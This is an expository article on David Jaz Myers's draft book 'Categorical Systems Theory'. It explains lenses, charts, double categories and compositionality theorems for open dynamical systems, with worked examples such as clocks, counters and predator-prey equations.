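# David Jaz Myers's Draft Book "Categorical Systems Theory"

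## What the draft is and the problem it addresses

*Categorical Systems Theory* is an unfinished, freely available book by the mathematician David Jaz Myers. It is about how systems of many kinds fit together into larger ones, and when knowing how the parts behave is enough to work out how the whole behaves. It uses category theory, a branch of algebra that studies how things compose. Myers is a research scientist at the Topos Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, and his page there describes his aim as a "practical foundation for general systems theory".

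A general theory of systems is difficult because "system" means something different in every field. A computer scientist may mean an automaton, a machine that reads symbols one at a time and changes state as it reads. In planning problems, a system is often a Markov decision process, where an agent picks actions that lead to new states with certain probabilities. Physicists write differential equations, and electrical engineers draw circuits. A chemist or an epidemiologist may use a Petri net, a diagram of species (such as molecules, or healthy and infected people) and the reactions that turn some into others.

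No single definition obviously covers all of these. Automata, decision processes and differential equations have states that change, but a circuit diagram shows only parts and wires, and has no "next state" until the physics is specified. Myers (2023), in the slides *Doctrines of Dynamical Systems*, describes a system as "a whole composed of interacting parts" and lists more than a dozen kinds. Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, think that people "shouldn't have to" agree on a stricter definition, since different problems call for different notions of system.

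### Internals and interface

The theory doesn't fix what a system is. Myers explains what it is about most plainly in *Categorical systems theory*, a November 2021 post on the Topos Institute's blog, where he argues for separating a system's internals from its interface. Whoever models a system should state exactly how it can interact with its environment, and that statement is the interface. Systems should then affect each other only through their interfaces. An outsider therefore needs to know only what happens at the interface, and a guarantee about the system's behaviour can be stated without mentioning its internals.

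The interface depends on the kind of system. A circuit's interface is its exposed ports, and a software library's is the set of functions that other programs may call. For a set of differential equations, it is the free parameters and some variables that can set the parameters of other equations. For a Petri net, it is the species shared with other nets.

Myers notes that hardware and software engineers have long worked this way, because it lets them build a large system one component at a time. He complains that the practice hasn't spread through the rest of science, so someone still has to work out what the interface should be for each kind of model.

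That work can go wrong. Suppose a model of a kitchen treats each appliance's plug as its whole interface. An oven also warms a refrigerator beside it, so the model will get the refrigerator's power consumption wrong, however well it describes each appliance. The modeller has to add heat to the interface. In *Double Categories of Open Systems* (2025), an overview of related work, the mathematician John Baez calls the picture of systems attached along interfaces "an idealization, but a useful one", which seems right.

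### Closed and open systems

For systems that do have states, Myers (2020), in *Double Categories of Open Dynamical Systems (Extended Abstract)*, starts by loosely describing a dynamical system as a way things might be, together with a way they might change given how they are. A state is one of the ways things might be. For example, the states of a traffic light on a fixed timer form a set $S$, and an update function $u : S \to S$ sends each state to the next. Nothing outside the light affects it, so it is a closed system.

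If the light has a button for pedestrians, the next state depends on both the present state and whether someone has pressed the button, so the update becomes $u : S \times I \to S$, where $I$ is the set of inputs. A readout function $r : S \to O$ gives the colour the light shows in each state, where $O$ is the set of outputs. If the controller counts the seconds since the last change, the count is part of the state but not of the output, since drivers see only the colour. The light is an open system because it takes inputs from its surroundings and exposes some variables of its state.

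Other kinds of system become open in the same way. In a closed Markov model the update is $u : S \to DS$, where $DS$ is the set of probability distributions on $S$. Making the update also depend on an action and adding a readout gives a Markov decision process. A differential equation $ds/dt = u(s)$ becomes $ds/dt = u(s, i)$, a family of equations, one for each value of the parameter $i$.

Many of the systems that scientists want to model are open, and isolating them from their environment destroys them. Myers's example is a living cell, which dies when cut off from everything outside it. Baez observes that mathematicians have nonetheless proved much more about closed systems, mainly because they are easier to understand. Closed systems are also less interesting to combine, since they do not interact and studying each one separately is enough to understand the combination.

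### Categories

The 2021 post introduces categories through a mistake that calculus students make. Plugging $g(x) = x^3$ into $f(x) = 1/(1 - x^2)$ gives $1/(1 - x^6)$, which looks fine, but plugging in the constant function $h(x) = 1$ gives $1/0$, which is undefined. A student can avoid this by checking every composite separately, but the checks quickly get complicated and require knowing how each function works inside.

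In category theory, this check comes at the start. Every function must have a definite domain, the set of things it accepts, and a definite codomain, a set containing all its values. Together these form the function's interface. The function above is then $f : \mathbb{R} - \{-1, 1\} \to \mathbb{R}$, and we can apply any function with codomain $\mathbb{R} - \{-1, 1\}$ before it without checking anything further.

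A category generalizes this by replacing functions with arrows, which need not be functions. It has objects, and each arrow runs from one object to another. An arrow $f : A \to B$ composes with an arrow $g : B \to C$ to give an arrow $g \circ f : A \to C$, read "g after f". Composition is associative, and every object has an identity arrow that changes nothing when composed with another arrow. For example, train journeys form a category whose objects are stations and whose arrows are itineraries. Two itineraries compose when the second begins where the first ends, and the identity at each station is the itinerary of staying there.

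Circuits also compose in roughly this way. Myers takes a circuit $f : A \to B$ with three loose wires $A$ on its left and two loose wires $B$ on its right, and a circuit $g : B \to C$ with two loose wires on its left and none on its right. Joining the right wires of $f$ to the left wires of $g$ gives $g \circ f$. Any other circuit $h : B \to D$ with two wires on its left could be joined to $f$ in the same way.

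### Functors and compositionality theorems

A circuit diagram is easy to draw and to take apart, but nobody can read a voltage off it directly. To predict measurements an engineer needs a second description, in terms of quantities. A functor is a translation from one category to another that respects composition. It sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, and for every pair of arrows that fit together it satisfies

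$$R(g \circ f) = R(g) \circ R(f).$$

A functor also sends identities to identities. On the railway, distance is a functor. It sends each itinerary to a number, numbers compose by addition, and the length of a joined journey is the sum of the lengths of its legs. The fare usually isn't a functor, because a through ticket can cost less than two separate ones. Since the equation holds for some quantities and fails for others, someone has to prove it for each new quantity.

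In Myers's circuit example, which follows work by Baez and Brendan Fong, $R$ is "black-boxing". It sends a circuit to the relation it imposes between the potentials and currents at its terminals, and discards everything inside. The equation then means that an engineer can wire two circuits together and analyse the result, or analyse each circuit at its own terminals and compose the two relations, and get the same answer.

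For example, let $f$ be a 2-ohm resistor between terminals 1 and 2, and $g$ a 3-ohm resistor between terminals 2 and 3. Then $R(f)$ consists of the potentials and currents for which the same current $I$ enters and leaves and $V_1 - V_2 = 2I$. Likewise, $R(g)$ requires $V_2 - V_3 = 3I$. The composite relation contains the outer values for which some potential and current at terminal 2 satisfy both relations. Adding the equations removes $V_2$ and leaves $V_1 - V_3 = 5I$, which is the relation for the two resistors in series. We can then calculate that ten volts across the pair drives two amperes without knowing $V_2$. A single 5-ohm resistor between terminals 1 and 3 has the same relation, so the relation doesn't determine the circuit.

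This is a compositionality theorem, a term Myers uses in his 2023 slides for any way of deducing behaviours, facts or properties of a composite system from its components and the pattern that joins them. The property need not be a number or a relation. Patterson (2026), in *Call for applications*, a job advertisement from the Topos Institute, gives the example of a chemical plant in which the fluid in the tanks must never rise above a critical level. An engineer checks a suitable property of each component and some further properties of the interfaces between them, and hopes to infer that the whole plant is safe. The compositionality theorem makes this inference valid.

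Libkind and Myers grant that the parts do not always determine all the behaviours of the whole. Often, though, composing the behaviours of the parts yields some of the behaviours of the whole, and one can then study the difference. Similarly, if a through train ticket never costs more than two separate tickets, the sum of the separate fares is an upper bound on the through fare, even when the two are not equal.

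### Why two kinds of arrow

An ordinary category of circuits records how circuits join, but not how one circuit, or one system of any kind, maps to another. Libkind and Myers count many things as such maps. A coarse-grained model is a map from a detailed system to a simpler one, and an attractor is a subsystem of a larger system. A trajectory, the course a system takes through its states over time, is a map into the system. Many of these maps must also change the interface, which earlier frameworks often didn't allow.

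A double category includes both. It has objects, two kinds of arrow between them, and squares. Opposite sides of a square are arrows of the same kind, and the square records that its four arrows are compatible. In the railway example, we can add itineraries between towns, on a coarser map, and a second kind of arrow from each station to its town. A square then consists of an itinerary between two stations, an itinerary between two towns, and the two arrows from the stations to their towns. It exists when replacing each station by its town turns the first itinerary into the second. Squares join end to end, so if each leg of a journey matches its coarse version, the whole journey does too. They also stack, for example when one square goes from stations to towns and the next goes from towns to countries. Four squares in a two-by-two block give the same result whether we join or stack them first.

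Baez's second reason for using double categories comes from gluing circuits together. The order in which three circuits are joined can change how the nodes of the result are labelled, but it doesn't change the circuit in any way that matters. Composition is therefore associative only up to relabelling, which an ordinary category doesn't permit. Double categories, as Baez and most others now define them, allow this in one of their two directions.

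Myers's own double category has interfaces as its objects. Its two kinds of arrow are lenses, which describe wiring, and charts, which describe how one system maps into another.

### From extended abstract to book project

Myers was at Johns Hopkins University when he published the 2020 extended abstract, which already contains the general definition of an open system and the double category of interfaces. In October 2020 he gave a talk on paradigms of composition, the general styles of joining systems. The draft book came next, and people usually cite it with the date 2021. Libkind and Myers describe it as an expansion of the approach in the abstract. The abstract uses the term "doctrine" for the choice of what counts as a space of states, an input and a change of state. Recent work such as *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (Lynch, Myers and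 colleagues, 2026) uses "tangency" instead.

The text probably changed after 2021. Baez cites it "as of September 3, 2023", which might only be the day he consulted it, but *Dynamical Systems as Functorial Realisations of Abstract Evolution Shapes* (2026) also dates it to 2023. It has no publisher. The Topos Institute's *Books* list gives only an online link for it, next to a volume by Nelson Niu and David Spivak that Cambridge University Press published in 2025. The nLab, a research wiki for category theorists, lists it under monographs as a "book project".

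Another book may supersede the draft. In November 2026 Patterson wrote that Myers, Brown, Capucci and collaborators are preparing a book on the double operadic theory of systems, Libkind and Myers's 2025 framework, which builds on the draft. Patterson leaves open what will happen to the draft then.

The institute's short description, also titled *Categorical systems theory*, presents an open-access book on modelling complex systems that formally defines dynamical systems, systems theories and systems doctrines. The institute's 2022 annual report, *The Journey So Far, and The Path Ahead*, counts the book among the year's research highlights, but this praise is not independent, since the same report lists Myers as a visiting researcher. According to a reader's online notes, *Categorical Systems Theory*, the draft recommends starting with Brendan Fong and David Spivak's introductory textbook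 *Seven Sketches in Compositionality*. If the notes are accurate, Myers expects readers to have some acquaintance with category theory but not a specialist's training.

The best outside evidence is a single exchange from February 2024 on a chat server for category theorists. In the thread *Lenses/Optics and Machines*, Sean Wu asked for beginner-friendly references on lenses and how they model automata. Nathaniel Virgo pointed him to Myers's book, which he called "a fairly complete draft of a whole textbook" on the subject. Wu hadn't come across it before.

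## Lenses: wiring together deterministic, nondeterministic and differential systems

Computer scientists call a deterministic open system, such as the traffic light with a button, a Moore machine. It has a readout $r : S \to O$ and an update $u : S \times I \to S$. At each step, a machine in state $s$ outputs $r(s)$, receives an input $i$ and moves to state $u(s, i)$.

The blog post *modelling tic tac toe* (2025), whose author learned about lenses from Myers's draft, explains them with a clock and an a.m./p.m. indicator. The clock's states are the hours 1 to 12. It displays its state, and each update moves it on by one hour, with 1 following 12. Nothing outside affects it, so its set of inputs has one element, $*$. The indicator has two states, a.m. and p.m., and displays its state too. It takes an hour as input, switches if that hour is 11, and otherwise stays as it is. It uses 11 rather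 than 12 because both machines update at the same moment, so the indicator switches as the clock moves from 11 to 12.

In a Moore machine, an input can affect the output only by first changing the state, whereas in a Mealy machine the output can depend on the input directly. The Moore machine's one-step delay can be awkward. When the post later models tic-tac-toe as two players and a board, two moves take four steps, because a player has to store the board in its state before replying. But the delay also means that machines can be wired in a feedback loop without any output depending on itself within a single step, since the present states alone determine all the outputs.

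### Lenses and their composition

To join systems, a modeller has to specify how the outputs of the whole come from the outputs of the parts, and which inputs the parts receive. A lens contains both. Write an interface as a pair $\binom{I}{O}$, with inputs above outputs. A lens

$$\binom{w^\sharp}{w} : \binom{I_1}{O_1} \leftrightarrows \binom{I_2}{O_2}$$

consists of two functions, $w : O_1 \to O_2$ and $w^\sharp : O_1 \times I_2 \to I_1$. It helps to picture a box, with the first interface inside it and the second on its surface. The function $w$ turns inner outputs into outer outputs. The function $w^\sharp$ goes the other way and calculates the inner inputs. It depends on $O_1$ as well as $I_2$ because the output of one part may be the input of another.

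If a second lens $\binom{v^\sharp}{v}$ goes from $\binom{I_2}{O_2}$ to $\binom{I_3}{O_3}$, the two compose. The forward function of the composite is $v \circ w$, and its backward function is

$$(o_1, i_3) \mapsto w^\sharp\big(o_1,\ v^\sharp(w(o_1), i_3)\big).$$

In this calculation, $w$ first sends $o_1$ to $w(o_1)$. Then $v^\sharp$ combines $w(o_1)$ with the outermost input $i_3$ to give an input for the middle interface, and $w^\sharp$ combines that middle input with $o_1$ to give the innermost input.

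A system is itself a lens, with $\binom{S}{S}$ as its inner interface. A lens from $\binom{S}{S}$ to $\binom{I}{O}$ consists of a readout function $S \to O$ and an update function $S \times I \to S$. The lower $S$ holds the present state, and the upper $S$ holds the next one.

We can therefore compose a system with a lens $\binom{w^\sharp}{w}$ from $\binom{I}{O}$ to $\binom{I'}{O'}$. The new system has the same states. Its readout is $w \circ r$, and its update is

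$$(s, i') \mapsto u\big(s,\ w^\sharp(r(s), i')\big).$$

Wiring systems together starts with their parallel product, in which they run side by side without interacting. A state of the product is a list of states, one for each system, and its inputs and outputs are lists of the same kind. The product of the clock and the indicator still takes an hour as input from outside. The lens with $w(h, m) = (h, m)$ and $w^\sharp((h, m), *) = (*, h)$ keeps both displays visible and feeds the clock's hour to the indicator. The composite moves from (11, a.m.) to (12, p.m.), then to (1, p.m.).

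Composition of lenses is associative, so an engineer can either wire some parts into a subassembly and then install it in a larger machine, or combine the two wiring plans first and apply the combined plan to the parts. Both methods produce the same machine.

### Wiring diagrams

A wiring diagram shows the parts as boxes inside a larger box. Each input of an inner box receives exactly one wire, either from an output of an inner box or from an input of the outer box. Each output of the outer box receives one wire from an inner output. An inner output may feed several wires or none. Recording where each wire starts gives the two functions of a lens.

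Some lenses don't come from a diagram of this kind, because their functions also do calculations. Libkind and Myers credit the draft with the exact statement that wiring diagrams are the lenses in a free cartesian category, where functions only copy, discard or rearrange values. The draft also allows "function boxes" on the wires, which add further operations.

An example from Libkind and Myers shows why this matters. A mod 2 counter has states 0 and 1, outputs its state, switches on input 1 and stays put on input 0. They wire two of these together, sending the outer input $a$ to the first counter and the first counter's output $b_1$ to the second, and call the result a mod 4 counter. If we write the first counter's digit on the right and hold $a$ at 1, the state runs through 00, 01, 10, 11 and back to 00. But if $a$ is 0 when the state is 01, the first counter stays put while the second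 still receives a 1 and switches, so the state becomes 11. A true mod 4 counter would stay at 01. Sending $a \times b_1$ to the second counter fixes this, because the product is 1 only when both are 1. The wiring is still a lens, but the diagram now needs a box that multiplies.

Most of this material is older than the draft. Vagner, Spivak and Lerman had already used wiring diagrams to compose open differential equations, and Schultz, Spivak and Vasilakopoulou continued that work in *Dynamical Systems and Sheaves* (2016). In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026), Capucci and Myers credit Spivak, Vasilakopoulou and their collaborators with starting the treatment of Moore machines as lenses. The generalized lenses that Myers uses come from a 2019 paper by Spivak. Libkind, Baas and colleagues (2021) also build on this earlier work, using wiring diagrams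 to compose discrete and continuous deterministic systems in layers. Myers contributes here a general definition of open system, which covers many kinds of system by varying what counts as a change of state.

### Other kinds of change

Suppose the indicator's switch is worn and sometimes sticks. At 11 in the morning the next state might be a.m. or p.m., so the update gives the set {a.m., p.m.}. If we know that the switch sticks one time in a hundred, the update can give the probabilities 0.01 and 0.99 instead. We could also attach a reward of $-1$ to the outcome in which it sticks. In each case only the target of the update is different:

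| System | Target of the update | Meaning of $u(s, i)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | $S$ | the next state |
| Nondeterministic | $\mathcal{P}S$, the subsets of $S$ | the possible next states |
| Markov decision process | $DS$, the distributions on $S$ | the probability of each next state |
| The same with rewards | $D(\mathbb{R} \times S)$ | the probability of each reward and next state together |
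| Differential | $T_sS$, the tangent vectors at $s$ | the velocity at which the state is changing |

If a state consists of $n$ numbers, a tangent vector is a list of $n$ rates of change, not another state. On a curved space of states, such as the surface of a sphere, the possible tangent vectors also differ from point to point, which is why $T_sS$ has the subscript $s$.

The formula for wiring works in every row. It replaces the input $i$ by $w^\sharp(r(s), i')$ and leaves the result of the update alone, so the same lens can wire together automata or differential equations. The readout is always an ordinary function, so even in a Markov decision process, which changes state at random, the present state fully determines what an observer sees.

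### The general definition

In Myers's 2020 abstract, a tangency (there still a "doctrine") is an indexed category $\mathrm{Bun} : \mathcal{C}^{op} \to \mathbf{Cat}$ with a section $T$ of its Grothendieck construction. Put into words, it consists of the following:

- A category $\mathcal{C}$ of spaces, which serve as spaces of states and of outputs. Readouts are arrows in $\mathcal{C}$.
- For each space $C$, a category $\mathrm{Bun}(C)$ of bundles over $C$. A bundle is a family with one member for each point of $C$, such as the set of inputs available at each output.
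- For each arrow $r : S \to O$, a way to pull a bundle $I$ over $O$ back to a bundle $r^*I$ over $S$. The inputs available in state $s$ are those available at the output $r(s)$. Pulling back goes against the direction of $r$, which is why the definition has $\mathcal{C}^{op}$, the category $\mathcal{C}$ with its arrows reversed.
- For each space $S$, a chosen bundle $TS$ of the changes possible in each state, with a rule for carrying changes along any arrow from $S$ to another space. The Grothendieck construction gathers the bundles over all spaces into one category, and the section $T$ picks out one bundle for each space.

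A system consists of spaces $S$ and $O$, a bundle $I$ over $O$, a readout $r : S \to O$, and an update $u : r^*I \to TS$ in $\mathrm{Bun}(S)$. In the deterministic case, a bundle is a set, an arrow from $A$ to $B$ over $C$ is a function $C \times A \to B$, and $TS$ is $S$, so the update is a function $S \times I \to S$, as before.

Bundles allow the available inputs to depend on the output. The board in *modelling tic tac toe* accepts a move to an occupied square and then ignores it. If the board always showed its current position as output, the inputs at each position could be limited to the empty squares.

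For differential equations, $\mathcal{C}$ consists of smooth spaces and $TS$ is the tangent bundle, which collects the velocities at every state. A bundle over $O$ is a submersion, a smooth map $I \to O$ whose derivative is onto at every point, so the inputs available at each output form a smooth space. According to a reply to Owen's forum post *Open classical mechanical systems via lenses*, section 3.5.2 of the draft covers this case as the "theory of differential systems", and Owen's bundles are vector bundles, a narrower class than the draft's submersions.

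### Running uncertain systems in parallel

To form the parallel product of two systems, we have to combine a change in each system into a single change of the pair. For next states and for velocities, we list the two together. For sets of possible next states $U_1$ and $U_2$, the possible pairs are $U_1 \times U_2$. For distributions, we multiply the probabilities. If one switch sticks with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.2, then both stick with probability 0.02, only the first with 0.08, only the second with 0.18 and neither with 0.72.

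Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two outcomes are independent, given the present states and inputs. If damp weather makes both switches stick, their parallel product gives the wrong joint probabilities. The modeller can add the weather as a third system and wire it to both switches.

Myers's 2020 abstract uses monads to treat sets and distributions together. A monad $M$ turns each set $S$ into a set $MS$ of uncertain elements of $S$, and has a rule for flattening two layers of uncertainty into one. For subsets, this rule takes the union of a set of sets. The rule is necessary because the lenses themselves may be uncertain. A wire might deliver any of several inputs, and the update might have several results for each input.

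In a footnote, Myers says that the parallel product also requires the monad to be commutative. We can combine uncertain elements of $S_1$ and $S_2$ by going through the possibilities for the first and then the second, or the other way round. In a commutative monad, both orders give the same element of $M(S_1 \times S_2)$. The monads for subsets and probability distributions are commutative, but the monad for ordered lists is not. From the lists $[a, b]$ and $[x, y]$, one order gives $ax, ay, bx, by$ and the other gives $ax, bx, ay, by$.

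With lists, a diagram of two processes side by side would have no definite meaning. Suppose two separate processes each have two stages. We could complete each process and then combine the results, or combine the first stages and then the second stages. These two methods can give the results in different orders.

Libkind and Myers don't require $M$ to be a monad. In their version the wiring is always deterministic and uncertainty enters only through the update, so two layers of $M$ never need flattening. $M$ can be any functor with a consistent way of combining an element of $MS_1$ with one of $MS_2$, regardless of which system comes first. However, a noisy wire must then be modeled as a system with its own state, which delays the signal by a step.

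### Rabbits and foxes

Myers's main example of wiring joins two populations. Rabbits $R$ reproduce at rate $\alpha$ and predators eat them at rate $\beta$, while foxes $F$ reproduce at rate $\gamma$ and die at rate $\delta$:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \alpha R - \beta R, \qquad \frac{dF}{dt} = \gamma F - \delta F.$$

Each equation is an open system that takes two rates as inputs and exposes its population. The parallel product of the two systems has the state $(R, F)$ and four inputs, but the foxes still do not affect the rabbits.

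The wiring should make predation proportional to the number of foxes, and fox births proportional to the number of rabbits. The lens leaves the outputs $(R, F)$ as they are. Its backward function is

$$\big((R, F), (\alpha, c, d, \delta)\big) \mapsto (\alpha,\ cF,\ dR,\ \delta),$$

which sets $\beta = cF$ and $\gamma = dR$. Composing gives the Lotka-Volterra equations, the standard model of predators and prey:

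$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \alpha R - cFR, \qquad \frac{dF}{dt} = dRF - \delta F.$$

Here $c$ and $d$ are inputs of the combined system, so another system could control them. For example, if the cover available to rabbits varied with the season, a model of the vegetation could supply $c$. In *Double Categories of Dynamical Systems*, the slides for a June talk, Myers (2020) instead builds $c$ and $d$ into the diagram as constants, leaving only rabbit births and fox deaths as inputs. In both versions the lens performs multiplication, so the diagram needs function boxes as well as wires.

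Suppose there are 100 rabbits and 10 foxes, with $\alpha = 0.1$, $c = 0.02$, $d = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The lens gives $\beta = 0.02 \times 10 = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.001 \times 100 = 0.1$. The rabbit population then changes at a rate of $0.1 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 100 = -10$, and the fox population at a rate of $0.1 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$.

### The Euler method

A computer usually solves such equations approximately, in small steps of time. The simplest way is the Euler method, which assumes that the rates stay constant during each step. For a step of length $\varepsilon$, it replaces the differential update $u$ by the discrete update

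$$E_\varepsilon(u)(s, i) = s + \varepsilon\, u(s, i).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the rabbit population goes from 100 to $100 - 1 = 99$ and the fox population from 10 to $10 + 0.05 = 10.05$.

We could instead apply the Euler method to each species separately, then wire the results together. The rabbit system becomes a Moore machine with update $R + \varepsilon(\alpha R - \beta R)$, and the fox system becomes one with update $F + \varepsilon(\gamma F - \delta F)$. The same lens supplies $\beta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, and the machines again move to 99 and 10.05.

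The two routes agree for any lens and any differential system, since both give the update

$$s + \varepsilon\, u\big(s,\ w^\sharp(r(s), i')\big).$$

Wiring before or after the approximation gives the same system, because wiring only affects the input to $u$ and the Euler method only affects what happens to the result of $u$. The machines must use the same step length and exchange outputs at every step. After a second step, the wired machines give 98.0001 rabbits, but a rabbit machine that still used the original 10 foxes would give 98.01. Both orders have the same error, so their agreement doesn't make the Euler method accurate.

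Libkind and Myers describe the Euler method as a morphism of tangencies, a translation from one systems theory to another, and cite a proposition in the draft that presents it this way. The translation turns each kind of change in the first theory into a change in the second. The Euler method turns a velocity $v$ at a state $s$ into the next state $s + \varepsilon v$.

The Euler method can introduce a discrepancy when we map one space of states to another. Suppose we track the square of the number of rabbits. Taking the Euler step and then squaring gives $99^2 = 9801$. The square starts at 10,000 and changes at a rate of $2 \times 100 \times (-10) = -2000$, so stepping the square directly gives 9800. Myers's slides therefore call the Euler method an "approximate example" of such a translation, with a discrepancy of order $\varepsilon^2$. The discrepancy vanishes for affine maps (a linear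 map plus a constant). For wiring, the two routes agree exactly.

More accurate methods are harder to make compatible with wiring. The midpoint method, a Runge-Kutta method, estimates the state halfway through a step and uses the rates there for the whole step. Applied to the wired equations, it gives 99.000025 rabbits after the first step. Applied to the rabbits alone, with predation held at 0.2, it gives 99.005, because the rabbit machine doesn't have the number of foxes at the midpoint. A compatible version would have to let the machines exchange their midpoint values too. Libkind and Myers expect that Runge-Kutta methods can also be written as morphisms of tangencies, which would recover a compositionality theorem that Ngotiaoco proved, but they leave this for later work.

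## Charts and behaviours: from the parts to the whole

A lens describes how systems are wired together, but it can't describe how one system maps to another. Suppose we want to forget the a.m./p.m. indicator and follow only the clock. Each reading of the pair should give a reading of the clock, and each input to the pair should give an input to the clock, so both have to travel forward. A chart

$$\binom{f_\flat}{f} : \binom{I_1}{O_1} \rightrightarrows \binom{I_2}{O_2}$$

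therefore consists of functions $f : O_1 \to O_2$ and $f_\flat : O_1 \times I_1 \to I_2$. In a lens, the second function is $w^\sharp : O_1 \times I_2 \to I_1$, with $I_1$ and $I_2$ the other way round.

The function $f_\flat$ may use the output as well as the input, because which input corresponds to a given one can depend on the current output. One example is a chart from the mod 2 counter's interface to that of a memory cell. The cell displays a bit and replaces it with whatever bit arrives, so switching the counter with input 1 corresponds to sending the cell a 1 if the display is 0, and a 0 if the display is 1. The chart leaves outputs unchanged and has $f_\flat(o, i) = o + i$ modulo 2.

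### Squares and maps of systems

Take two lenses, $w$ from $\binom{I_1}{O_1}$ to $\binom{J_1}{P_1}$ and $v$ from $\binom{I_2}{O_2}$ to $\binom{J_2}{P_2}$. Let $f$ be a chart between their inner interfaces and $g$ a chart between their outer ones. These four arrows form a square exactly when, for every inner output $o \in O_1$ and outer input $j \in J_1$,

$$g(w(o)) = v(f(o)),$$
$$f_\flat\big(o,\ w^\sharp(o, j)\big) = v^\sharp\big(f(o),\ g_\flat(w(o), j)\big).$$

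The first equation compares two routes from an inner output on the first side to an outer output on the second side. The second equation compares two routes from an outer input on the first side to an inner input on the second side.

A system is a lens whose inner interface is $\binom{S}{S}$, so a map of systems is a square of this kind. Its inner chart applies a single function $\varphi : S \to S'$ to both the present state and the next one. The equations become

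$$g(r(s)) = r'(\varphi(s)),$$
$$\varphi(u(s, i)) = u'\big(\varphi(s),\ g_\flat(r(s), i)\big).$$

The displays must match, and updating then applying $\varphi$ must give the same state as applying $\varphi$ then updating. For a differential equation, the left side of the second equation is the derivative of $\varphi$ applied to the velocity $u(s,i)$.

The function $\varphi(h, m) = h$, which drops the indicator, satisfies both equations. The function in the other direction, $h \mapsto (h, \text{a.m.})$, fails the second one because the pair moves from (11, a.m.) to (12, p.m.), not (12, a.m.). Taking $\varphi$ to be the identity also gives a map from the counter to the memory cell, since both sides of the second equation are $s + i$ modulo 2.

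### Behaviours as maps out of simple systems

Let the counting clock be the system whose states are the natural numbers. It displays its state, has a single input $*$, and moves from $n$ to $n + 1$. Consider a map from it to a system $S$, and write $s_n = \varphi(n)$, $o_n = g(n)$ and $i_n = g_\flat(n, *)$. The two equations are then

$$o_n = r(s_n), \qquad s_{n+1} = u(s_n, i_n).$$

So a map from the counting clock is exactly a trajectory of $S$, together with the inputs that drive it and the outputs it produces. If the indicator starts at a.m. and receives 10, 11 and 12, its trajectory begins a.m., a.m., p.m., p.m.

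Maps from other simple systems give other behaviours. The system with one state, one output and one input always stays in that state, so a map from it picks a steady state, meaning a state $s$ and an input $i$ with $u(s, i) = s$. For differential equations the condition is $u(s, i) = 0$, since the only velocity at a single point is zero. With the earlier rates for rabbits and foxes, 50 rabbits and 5 foxes form a steady state.

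Maps from a cycle of $n$ states into a system give the system's periodic orbits. The inputs must repeat along with the states, and $n$ need not be the shortest period. There are twelve maps from a 12-cycle to the twelve-hour clock, one for each starting hour. There are also twelve from a 24-cycle, which goes round the clock twice, but none from a 5-cycle. Capucci (2025) notes in *Representable Behaviour in Double Categorical Systems Theory* that one loop can wind around another only if the length of the second divides the length of the first.

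For differential equations, the counterpart of the counting clock is $ds/dt = 1$ on the real line. Its state is simply the time. A map from it to $S$ consists of a smooth path $\gamma$ and inputs $i(t)$ that satisfy

$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt}(t) = u(\gamma(t), i(t)),$$

so it is a solution for the given inputs. Myers (2020), in *Double Categories of Open Dynamical Systems*, calls this system the "walking trajectory". Some solutions don't last for all time. For example, the solution of $dx/dt = x^2$ that starts at 1 is $1/(1-t)$, which becomes infinite at $t = 1$. To cover solutions of length $\ell$, Myers restricts $ds/dt = 1$ to the interval $(0, \ell)$.

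### Representable behaviours

For a fixed system $C$, let $B_C(S)$ be the set of all maps from $C$ to $S$. Composing with a map from $S$ to $S'$ turns each element of $B_C(S)$ into an element of $B_C(S')$, so $B_C$ is a functor from systems to sets. A functor to sets is representable if it arises in this way from a fixed object, up to a one-to-one correspondence. The counting clock represents trajectories, and the one-state system represents steady states.

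Maps of systems preserve trajectories, steady states, periodic orbits and any other behaviour of interest for the same reason, which is that two maps compose, so no one has to check each kind of behaviour separately. For instance, forgetting the indicator must turn any trajectory of the pair into a trajectory of the clock. A map can also create steady states. Sending every state of the clock to the one-state system makes all the clock's trajectories constant.

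One representing system isn't always enough. Capucci represents runs of any finite length with a family of systems, one for each length.

### The composition theorem

Theorem 6.2 of Myers's 2020 abstract, which reappears in Section 5.3 of the draft, shows how representable behaviours combine. Let $C$ be a system that exposes its entire state, and let $H$ be its interface. For any interface $A$, write $\mathrm{Ch}(A)$ for the set of charts from $H$ to $A$. When $C$ is the counting clock, such a chart is a sequence of outputs and inputs that need not come from any actual system. Every behaviour $b$ of a system with interface $A$ contains a chart $\bar b$ in $\mathrm{Ch}(A)$ that records what happens at the interface.

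Now let $w$ be a lens from $A$ to $A'$. It relates a chart $a$ in $\mathrm{Ch}(A)$ to a chart $a'$ in $\mathrm{Ch}(A')$ when the two form a square with $w$ and the identity lens on $H$. For the counting clock, this means that at every step

$$o'_n = w(o_n), \qquad i_n = w^\sharp(o_n, i'_n).$$

The theorem gives a one-to-one correspondence

$$B_C(w \circ S) \cong \{(b, a') : b \in B_C(S),\ a' \in \mathrm{Ch}(A'),\ w \text{ relates } \bar b \text{ to } a'\}.$$

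We can find the behaviours of the wired system by taking those of the unwired system and keeping the ones whose inputs are what the wiring supplies. Myers says that we get the same result whether we substitute for the parameters before or after solving.

The proof is short for trajectories. A trajectory of the wired system satisfies $s_{n+1} = u(s_n, w^\sharp(r(s_n), i'_n))$. If we define $i_n$ as $w^\sharp(r(s_n), i'_n)$, the same states form a trajectory of $S$ with inputs $i_n$. Conversely, any trajectory of $S$ whose inputs have this form is a trajectory of the wired system with inputs $i'_n$. The theorem extends this correspondence to every representable behaviour and every tangency, and in its full form the correspondence also respects maps of systems.

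$S$ is usually a parallel product of several parts. For deterministic and differential systems, a behaviour of the product is a list with one behaviour from each part, so the theorem describes the behaviours of the whole system in terms of those of its parts.

### Matrices of sets

Myers states the theorem using spans. A span from $V$ to $W$ is a set $X$ with a function to $V$ and a function to $W$. For each $v$ and $w$, let $X_{vw}$ be the set of elements that go to both. The span is then a matrix whose entries are sets. To compose it with a span $Y$ from $W$ to $Z$, we take the pairs that agree in $W$:

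$$(X \times_W Y)_{vz} \cong \sum_{w \in W} X_{vw} \times Y_{wz}.$$

Here the sum is the disjoint union of sets. If the sets are finite, counting their elements gives ordinary matrix multiplication.

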